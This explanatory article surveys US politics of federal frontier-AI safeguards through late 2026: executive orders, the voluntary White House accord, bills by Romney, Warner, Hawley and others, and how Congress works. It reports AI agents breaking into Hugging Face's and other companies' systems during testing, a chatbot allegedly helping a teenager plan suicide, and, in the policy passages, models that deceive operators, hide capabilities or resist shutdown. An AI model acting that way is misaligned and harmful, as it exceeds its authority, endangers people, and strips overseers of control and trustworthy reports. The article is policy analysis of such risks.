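# Federal AI safeguards as a national priority in US politics

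## How AI safety came before Congress

Since 2023, members of both parties in the US Congress have called for federal rules on the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and some want to make those rules a national priority. Some are concerned about national security, some about the power of AI companies, and some about human survival, while others think the industry will grow faster under one clear set of rules. President Donald Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress have mostly put growth and competition with China first. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that governs how companies build, test or release these systems.

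The systems in question are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Because the most capable models keep changing, a rule has to specify which ones it covers, and most drafters do this by computing power, cost or the size of the developer. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. California's 2025 law uses the same number and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can work out before it starts training whether it will cross such a threshold.

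Under Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Such tests measure danger more directly than a count of computing operations does. But outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not cross it.

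### Promises and legal duties

A *federal AI safeguard* is a binding national rule on how companies build, test, report on or release AI systems. A company's own promise about these practices does not count.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary promises signed by Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an outside auditor who would assess those controls, and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports. They also agreed to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary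 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Some of the signers were already doing part of this or had promised it before, and the text says it may later "make sense to codify these steps" in law.

Codifying voluntary safety commitments would make them enforceable. A company that has only promised to test its model can cut the tests short when a rival is about to release. A legal duty to test would require the company to run the tests that a statute or an agency prescribes, and a regulator could fine it if it did not. A duty to report would require it to tell an agency about a dangerous result or an accident by a deadline, even when the news would hurt its share price. A duty to stop, the strictest of the three, would require it to hold back a model that fails, or switch one off when an agency orders it to.

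Legal duties also need definitions, since a court may have to apply them. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published as a draft dated July 22, 2026, includes among its covered risks a model evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model "did not materially contribute". Lawyers could argue over those words for years, but the words are much more specific than "robust internal controls".

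*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, argues against relying on developers' promises. It says that within about two years, all three of the top developers "walked back or worked around" their safety promises, but it gives no details of the three cases.

Some states have already turned AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills failed and that the approaches enacted were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Such laws mainly add a penalty for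 companies that abandon those practices.

There is no federal equivalent. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on June 16, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It does not address how anyone trains or tests a frontier model. The tracker is selective and now half a year old, but nothing has changed since. On November 27, Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relayed a New York Times report on the efforts in Congress and summed up the result as many proposals and no law.

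Trump's June order doesn't fill the gap either. It directs federal agencies but only invites developers to take part. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. General law still applies, and the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

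The government has some power even without a statute. In June, according to ARI, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. If ARI's account is right, officials can already slow a release when they want to, and a statute would add a published standard that binds them as well as the companies.

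### One rule, four framings

*Framing* means presenting an issue by stressing one harm, value or goal, which suggests who is to blame and what to do about it. For example, a proposal to require an outside examiner to test a frontier model before a company releases it could be framed in more than one way.

A senator who frames AI safety as a security issue will say that a hostile government or a criminal gang could use an AI model to attack American banks and power stations, and that Washington should learn what the model can do before the attackers do. In this framing, the culprit is foreign and the obvious examiner is an intelligence agency, which will keep the results secret.

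A colleague who distrusts large technology companies can defend the same test by saying that no firm should grade its own work when its mistakes harm the public. This colleague would blame the company and see secrecy as a favor to it, and so would want the examiner to publish its findings and people harmed by the model to be able to sue.

People who fear for human survival worry that a sufficiently capable model might permanently escape its developers' control, and they blame the race between developers. They accept testing before release, but think it may come too late because the danger could arise while the model is still in the laboratory. They therefore also want a power to halt development.

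Advocates who present AI safeguards as good for innovation blame hardly anyone. They argue that hospitals and banks will not buy AI they cannot trust, and that one national test costs a developer less than a different test in every state. They want the examiner to be quick and predictable, and to ask for no more than the risk warrants.

Politicians who frame AI safety differently can vote for the same sentence in a bill and still disagree about the next one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, told a Washington audience on September 15, 2026 that her bill would give the work on AI safety to Commerce officials, who would do it "out in the open", and not to the national security agencies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that remark and one from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce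 Committee, who wanted her colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants". Few politicians always use the same framing, and many change it depending on the audience.

### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. By mid-September 2026, the two chambers had dozens of bills on AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Each bill first goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings and a *markup*, the session where members amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. Most bills do not get past committee.

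AI bills are particularly prone to turf battles between committees because the subject touches commerce, defense, energy and the courts. In the article, Faisal blames these battles for much of the delay. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed in September to avoid them by creating a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Senate Commerce, said the same month that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but he was unsure whether the two parties could agree.

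A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, and the majority party's leaders control the schedule. In the House that is the Speaker, now Mike Johnson, and in the Senate it is the majority leader, now John Thune. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but they seldom do. Leaders who never schedule a vote can therefore block a bill that most members would support. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told Roll Call in September that he did not see an AI measure "to the point that it's going to have a vote".

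Most bills face a further hurdle in the Senate, where debate can continue until three-fifths of all senators vote to end it. That takes 60 votes when no seat is vacant. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority to pass. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a bill usually needs support from both. Congress can pass certain budget measures without the 60 votes, but a rule excludes provisions with no more than an incidental effect on spending or revenue, so a requirement to test AI models would be very unlikely to qualify.

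Both chambers must then pass identical text. If their versions differ, they can appoint a *conference committee* of members from both chambers to write a compromise, or send amendments back and forth until one chamber accepts the other's text. Sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them to a large bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization.

The finished bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present and voting. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI bill the next Congress passes will have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Londono also prefers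 light regulation, and counts the veto as a reason to expect moderate legislation. Supporters of stricter rules could see the veto as a reason for pessimism.

A bill also has to become law before the two-year Congress in which it was introduced ends. Otherwise its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over in committee, no matter how far it got. Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it went no further. In September 2026 they were still working on a successor, which they had not yet released.

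### From the 2023 hearings to the 2026 midterms

On May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licenses. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

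Congress passed nothing in response, and Biden acted alone. His executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to report their safety test results to the government. The requirement was legally binding but narrow, and it lasted until Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, which is one reason supporters of safeguards want a statute.

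Over the following months, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, the administration dismissed worries about AI and national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Bullock sees a marked change of tone after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. The June order followed. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the result a full circle. That description fits the subject of the review but not its legal force, because Trump's order asks developers to cooperate, whereas Biden's compelled them to.

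In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Until then, most warnings Congress had heard were about what AI might do in the future.

By September, people inside the AI industry were warning about safety. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted on September 15 that researchers had resigned over safety and that prominent figures in the field were asking for stronger government oversight. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing the work sometimes meant not training a model.

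Congress did not act. Trump had called the danger a hoax, neither party had settled on a plan, and several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on September 15 had not discussed AI regulation in depth. As the Senate began its last week before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The White House accord came on September 29.

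Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the result can't easily be read as a vote on AI. Smith also reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote and connects it with the coming change in Congress, which suggests that investors thought the result mattered. Republicans still control both chambers until the new members take their seats at noon on January 3, 2027, and any AI bill that has not become law by then will have to start over.

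## Safeguards as a matter of national security

Citing national security, Senator Mitt Romney of Utah, the Republican presidential nominee in 2012, proposed a bill that would let federal officials forbid the release of a frontier model. He made the proposal in his last weeks in office, which ended in January 2025. The new Congress will have this bill to start from when it takes up AI in January 2027.

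Supporters of federal safeguards argue that a model that is good enough at biology or at writing attack code could let a small group do harm that until now only governments could do. Most victims of an attack would not be customers of the company that built the model, so in their view the company has less reason than the public to pay for preventing one. They also argue that protecting the country from attack is the national government's job, which even people who want it to do little else accept, and that state governments are badly placed to take over because they see little of the classified intelligence about what foreign governments and terrorists are trying to do.

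### Romney's warning in 2023

At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful about it. He was then the senior Republican on a subcommittee on emerging threats chaired by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Poonia (2023) reported in *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* that Romney gave the example of a briefing where he had heard that about 100 scientists in the world could duplicate the smallpox virus, and that with AI a million people could.

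Romney did not say where the second number came from, and it is probably best treated as a guess. Someone with perfect instructions would still need a laboratory, materials and some practice. But a much smaller number would still be a concern, because if AI raised the number of capable people from 100 to 10,000, intelligence services could no longer hope to identify them all.

Gregory Allen of CSIS, one of the witnesses, said existing rules might not help. The government restricts access to dangerous germs such as anthrax by putting them on a list, but an AI system might help someone design a germ that isn't on it.

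Romney had no remedy to offer. The only promising idea he had heard was to keep better track of who had the powerful chips that AI needs, and to limit certain countries' access to them. He raised the possibility of an international agreement but doubted it was realistic. He also asked whether a new agency with expert staff would be a good idea, because 76-year-olds like him "can barely use our smartphones".

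Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND, gave Romney a more useful answer. Alstott said that most agencies could deal with AI in their own fields, with the Department of Transportation handling self-driving cars and the health department handling medical uses. But if someone released an AI that could be expected to kill millions of people, no agency clearly had the job of stopping it. Romney's later proposals were an attempt to fill that gap.

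### From a framework to a bill

In April 2024 Romney published a framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. They sent it as a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and asked the public for comments by May 17. According to the announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the framework called for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators did not settle whether an agency or a body coordinating existing agencies would provide that oversight.

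On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. In the bill, they chose the Commerce Department and expanded the list to include radiological threats, meaning weapons that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

By December, Romney was describing the danger more narrowly. In April he had spoken of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". His statement in the December release from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, repeated the sentence almost word for word but left out the reference to humanity. The omission may have been a routine edit, but it fits the bill, which treats AI as something that terrorists and hostile governments might use, and hardly at all as a danger in its own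 right.

### How the 2024 bill would have worked

The bill covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it and people in the United States could use it. Biden's executive order had set the same computing threshold. The model also had to be either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. The sponsors said in December 2024 that such models were "still yet to be developed", so they did not expect the bill to cover any model then on the market. Every two years the commerce secretary would have recommended changes to the definition, based on what models could do, but only Congress could have adopted them.

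A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the system. Its head, an under secretary with national security experience, would have needed Senate confirmation. The bill would have required eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more. The office would have needed experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and it could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, presumably because AI companies pay much more than the government does. The bill authorized $50 million, but a later spending law would have had to provide the money.

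A developer that wanted to release a model would first have run a test designed by the office. Hassan's office called it a "take-home test" because the developer would run it and send in the results. The test had to measure how much the model raised the risk from the five named threats above a baseline, which the bill defined as what a person could do without such a model. This is the right way to ask Romney's smallpox question, because a model that only repeats what is in a library does not raise the risk above the baseline, even if its answers look alarming.

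The under secretary could then have opened a review and would have had 90 days to finish it. If the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five risks, the under secretary could have prohibited the release, but would have had to explain why. The developer could have submitted new material and received a second review within another 90 days, or appealed to the commerce secretary.

Hassan's office compared this procedure with that of CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It also promised a "presumption of approval". The bill did not use that phrase but came fairly close to it in practice, because the under secretary did not have to review a model and could block one only after a review had found a danger.

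Relying on the developer's own test is the weakest part of the design. The office could ask for more material, but the bill did not require anyone outside the company to examine the model, so an official would have had to decide whether to believe results that showed no problems.

Two more sets of rules dealt with hardware. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report the facilities' locations. The bill set the cutoff at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, and a data center of that size running at full capacity would reach the 10^26 threshold in a little under 12 days. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to record who their foreign customers were, who owned them and where they would use the product. With these rules, Romney returned to the only idea he had thought promising in 2023.

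Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Companies that broke the other rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day. Executives at a very large developer would probably have worried more about the prison term than the fines.

The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, called the bill the first federal one to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and the American Institute of Physics records no further action in *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024). The bill expired with that Congress two weeks after its introduction, and Romney, who had not run again, left the Senate. He had called the bill a "starting point" for Congress and the incoming administration, and it had little time to become more than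 that. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the central idea returned in September 2026, when Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

Romney returned to the subject in a post on X on November 24, 2026, which Adams (2026) quotes in *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*. He wrote that the country had rushed AI along without safeguards to stay ahead of China, while selling China "the very chips they'd need to get ahead of us". He added that it "smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse". The post criticizes American policy and, unlike his earlier statements, doesn't mention terrorists or germs. Romney has favored limits on chip sales since 2023.

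### Warner and Slotkin in 2026

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has been chair or vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee for nearly a decade, and he cites that experience when he argues for testing AI models. In *Data centers, AI and what comes next*, he asks why anyone would let the most powerful models into the economy and national security systems without the kind of crash test a new car gets.

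Warner's proposal is stricter than the comparison with cars suggests. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve each model before it goes on sale. Romney's take-home test was closer to that arrangement. Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which he announced on July 21, 2026, would make developers register frontier models and give the NSA the model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. The NSA could therefore test the model itself instead of relying on the company's results. It would also hold another copy of the weights, which foreign spies would like to steal. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each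 day the model stayed available.

The bill would also set up a voluntary system for reporting AI accidents, modeled on aviation's. The bill was one part of a larger package, and Warner had political as well as professional reasons to promote it. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) noted that he had made AI a defining issue of his reelection campaign.

Warner introduced a second testing bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, on September 24. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. "It feels like this issue has arrived," Warner told reporters that day, according to Belmore's *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (2026). He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, though he said it probably would not work. He made the request on September 29, the day of the White House accord, and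 Ted Cruz objected. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Neither of his testing bills had become law by early December.

A senator can accept that AI is a security matter and still distrust the officials in charge of it. Sen. Mark Warner wants intelligence officials to test models, but he also wants to know what standard the models must meet. In August, he and four other Senate Democrats demanded answers from the Trump administration about its reviews of new models. His office complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security.

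Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, has drawn more drastic conclusions from the same concern. In an interview on December 6, 2026, she called for an immediate pause on new data centers, work on the most advanced models, and sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she called limits on the technology a pressing matter of national security. She also proposed a joint committee of Congress on AI, modeled on the one lawmakers created for atomic energy in 1946, saying, "This is a new technology, just like it was with nuclear power."

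### The comparison with nuclear technology

Slotkin has good reasons to cite this precedent. In the 1940s Congress faced a technology that few members understood, that had both military and civilian uses, and that could kill enormous numbers of people. It passed a law that put atomic energy under civilian control, rather than leaving it to the scientists or the generals, and set up a permanent committee whose members could learn the subject.

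In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that AI also resembles nuclear weapons in how much power it gives to individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of each leading AI company makes decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people, though not within half an hour, as a nuclear launch could. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving that decision to one person. They could reasonably feel the same way about leaving decisions about AI to an unelected chief executive.

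The first difference is ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs and the main factories that made them, and the new law gave it control of the nuclear material too. Private companies own today's frontier models and sell access to them. A new congressional committee would have no right to examine a model before release unless Congress also passed a law like Warner's or Romney's.

Models are also much easier to copy than bombs. A country that wants plutonium needs reactors and chemical plants, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors can weigh what they produce. A model's weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general-purpose capability. The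 harm comes later, from how people use it.

AI models are files that can be copied, so inspectors can't count them the way they count warheads, and a treaty limiting who holds existing models would be hard to enforce. If nobody can recall a model after its release, it needs to be tested beforehand. The nuclear precedent applies better to chips and data centers, which are physical, scarce and fairly easy to find. The provisions of Romney's bill that most resemble nuclear control called for data center owners to report their locations and chip sellers to identify their foreign customers.

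People who want faster AI development also compare AI to nuclear technology. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both meant the wartime effort to build the bomb first, whereas Slotkin means the oversight that came after it. The comparison makes AI sound important and dangerous, but it can lead a senator to support either a pause or a crash program.

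### Why the argument can attract Republicans

A Republican who dislikes regulation can support a security test without giving up much. National defense is the federal task that conservatives question least, and a senator who attributes the danger to terrorists or foreign governments can vote for the test without attacking American business. The sponsors of the 2024 bill made this easy by putting "American Dominance" in the title and comparing the bill's review to the existing review of foreign investment. Moran, supporting the bill, said that innovators had to be able to "secure a competitive edge over our adversaries".

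In September 2026, Thune accepted a version of the argument, telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). In the House, Celeste Maloy of Utah had produced an AI bill by August, which *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) presented as a question of whether the government or AI holds ultimate power. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania urged Congress to step in and work toward a global solution in a CBS News interview, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026). Even Trump's June order has the NSA decide which models are dangerous.

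The security argument has so far won sympathy but very few votes. Romney and Moran were the only Republicans on the 2024 bill, and Romney, a frequent critic of Trump, was about to retire. Thune has not brought a testing bill to a vote. Cruz blocked a bill that Warner had defended partly on security grounds. The argument seems to make it easier for a Republican to support safeguards, but it does not yet seem to have persuaded the leaders whose support a bill needs.

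### Jobs, children and loss of control

A narrow argument tends to produce a narrow law, as Romney's bill shows. One clause forbade the new office to require tests for any risk outside the five threats. The office could not have tested whether a chatbot would encourage a teenager to starve herself, or whether a model would put half the country's bookkeepers out of work, let alone stopped a release over either risk. Richard Blumenthal has described a wider aim for the frontier-model bill he wrote with Josh Hawley. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he says its examiners would look for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

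Loss of control is a harder case, because the bill covered some of it. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, wrote for ARI that the bill guarded against misuse and also misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that broke into computers on its own would pose a cyber risk, and the bill's definition of adversarial testing mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But those behaviors had to relate to one of the five threats, so a model that deceived its developers or resisted being switched off could have passed.

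The office's power to prohibit a model also came too late, because it applied only when the developer wanted to provide the model to outsiders. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. The bill's security and testing standards would have applied during development, but the office could not have prohibited a model at that stage.

The best reply to these objections is in Alstott's testimony. Agencies already dealt with other harms, at least in part, but none dealt with mass killing by means of AI, so it made sense to start there. A mistake there would also be the hardest to undo. The sponsors added that they wanted to avoid hampering innovation, and companies have less to fear from an official who can block a product if the list of threats is short.

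To catch anything the list had missed, the office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI every two years and report to Congress. That would have been a weak safeguard against loss of control, because an official who discovered such a danger could have reported it but could not have kept the model off the market.

Warner and Slotkin answer the objection differently, by pairing their security proposals with others. Warner's July package includes a fund to retrain workers and a bill against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). In the speech introducing it, reproduced by Capitol Releases, he said that Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" while social media reshaped politics, the economy and children. McNamara (2026) reports in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin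 calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* that Slotkin's plan includes an "AI Bill of Rights". In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) names the economy and the future of work before national security.

For these two senators, security is one of several reasons for safeguards, so the objection is weaker against them than against Romney's bill. The practical drawback is that Congress can pass a testing bill and leave the rest of a package in committee, which is the most likely outcome if Republicans support only the security part.

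## Safeguards as protection from technology companies

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who helped lead the Senate's 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, sees lost jobs and chatbots that harm children as the main reasons to regulate AI, though Romney's bill covered neither. Hawley belongs to the populist wing of his party, which sides with working people against a rich and well-connected elite, and he counts the AI companies among that elite. Steve Bannon, who helped run Trump's 2016 campaign and then advised him in the White House, makes much the same complaint. Both men want the government to restrain companies they consider unaccountable, but Hawley in particular has little faith in the federal agencies that would do it.

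### Jobs, electricity and children

When Compact magazine asked Hawley in February 2026 about the greatest risks from AI, he left the technical and security dangers to others and talked about workers losing their jobs. He argued that a republic needs independent citizens, and that people who can't earn a living are not independent. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone that some people in Silicon Valley favor, for the same reason. In June he wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that paying a man to do nothing does not solve his problem (Hawley, 2026).

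Hawley's evidence on jobs is mostly predictions. In a September 2025 speech, which his office summarized in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he cited a chief executive who thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. That executive sells AI, and so has a reason to make it sound that powerful. Hawley accepts that automation may create work elsewhere, but he doubts that a laid-off worker in Missouri can easily move to another industry or state.

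His evidence on electricity and water is firmer, at least about how voters feel. In the June article he described Festus, a Missouri river town of about 14,000, where hundreds of residents packed a school gymnasium to ask what a $6 billion data center would do to their bills and wells. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters voted out every council member up for reelection.

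The argument about children is the most concrete. Hawley invited the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, to speak to a Senate subcommittee he chairs. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. Hawley also cites a leaked document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. He said that talking to parents had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). The article also describes him as a possible 2028 presidential candidate who thinks these issues can turn his party against the industry.

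Hawley says his GUARD Act would allow a company to be prosecuted if its product made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026. It had not received a floor vote by June, which Hawley blamed on pressure from technology companies.

Hawley, a Christian conservative, says he judges any technology by what it does for the dignity of the individual, for labor and for the poor. People who share his faith may find this standard more persuasive than a forecast about superintelligence. It also means he would object to the industry's plans even if every model worked exactly as its developer intended, because a model could still replace a bookkeeper and enrich the model's owner.

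### Lawsuits instead of licenses

Altman had asked for a licensing agency at the 2023 hearing, but Hawley preferred the courts. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). He proposed a federal right of action, which would let people harmed by AI take the company to court.

His reason, given at the same hearing, was that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", according to a news report reproduced on techyes.pages.dev. *Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. For instance, a large AI developer might help write licensing rules that only companies its size could afford to meet.

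In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley said that parents can already sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and that he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

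Hawley applied the same idea to AI agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. He opened an investigation of OpenAI, which drew the reaction that it was "only a start" (Common Dreams, 2026, *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*). At a hearing on September 30, 2026, he said that the people who made an agent should be responsible if it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have since introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

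Hawley had said that the bill would hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that prosecutors may struggle with existing hacking laws because they have to prove intent, and few developers intend their agents to attack a hospital. Recklessness is easier to prove, since it's enough to show that the company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove fault. That would help people who cannot find out what happened inside an AI company, but it would also make careful developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

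Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country had to keep innovating to avoid falling behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was closer to Hawley and asked about fraud, harm to children and ways to report incidents.

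Lawsuits would not address all of Hawley's worries. A worker whose employer replaces him with software usually has no grounds to sue, because automating a job is legal. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything its developer owned, so the fear of a lawsuit would deter the company less than it should. Courts also act mainly after the harm, so identifying a dangerous model beforehand requires testing it.

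### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on September 29, 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The department already runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has scientists and buildings suited to secret work. But the bill provides no new money, and it calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. AI companies also want to hire people with those skills.

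The program would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Romney's bill. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how they built it. The bill counts a company as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask about a model long before its release. Like Romney's proposed office, though, the department could not shut down a model that a company was still testing in-house.

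No company could release a covered system, including as open source, without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Romney's bill capped the fine at $1 million a day, but it also made releasing a prohibited model punishable by prison, which Hawley's does not.

The department would test for "adverse AI incidents". These include foreign adversaries or terrorists using a system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators, such as by hiding what it can do. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which Romney's bill would not have allowed its office to test for.

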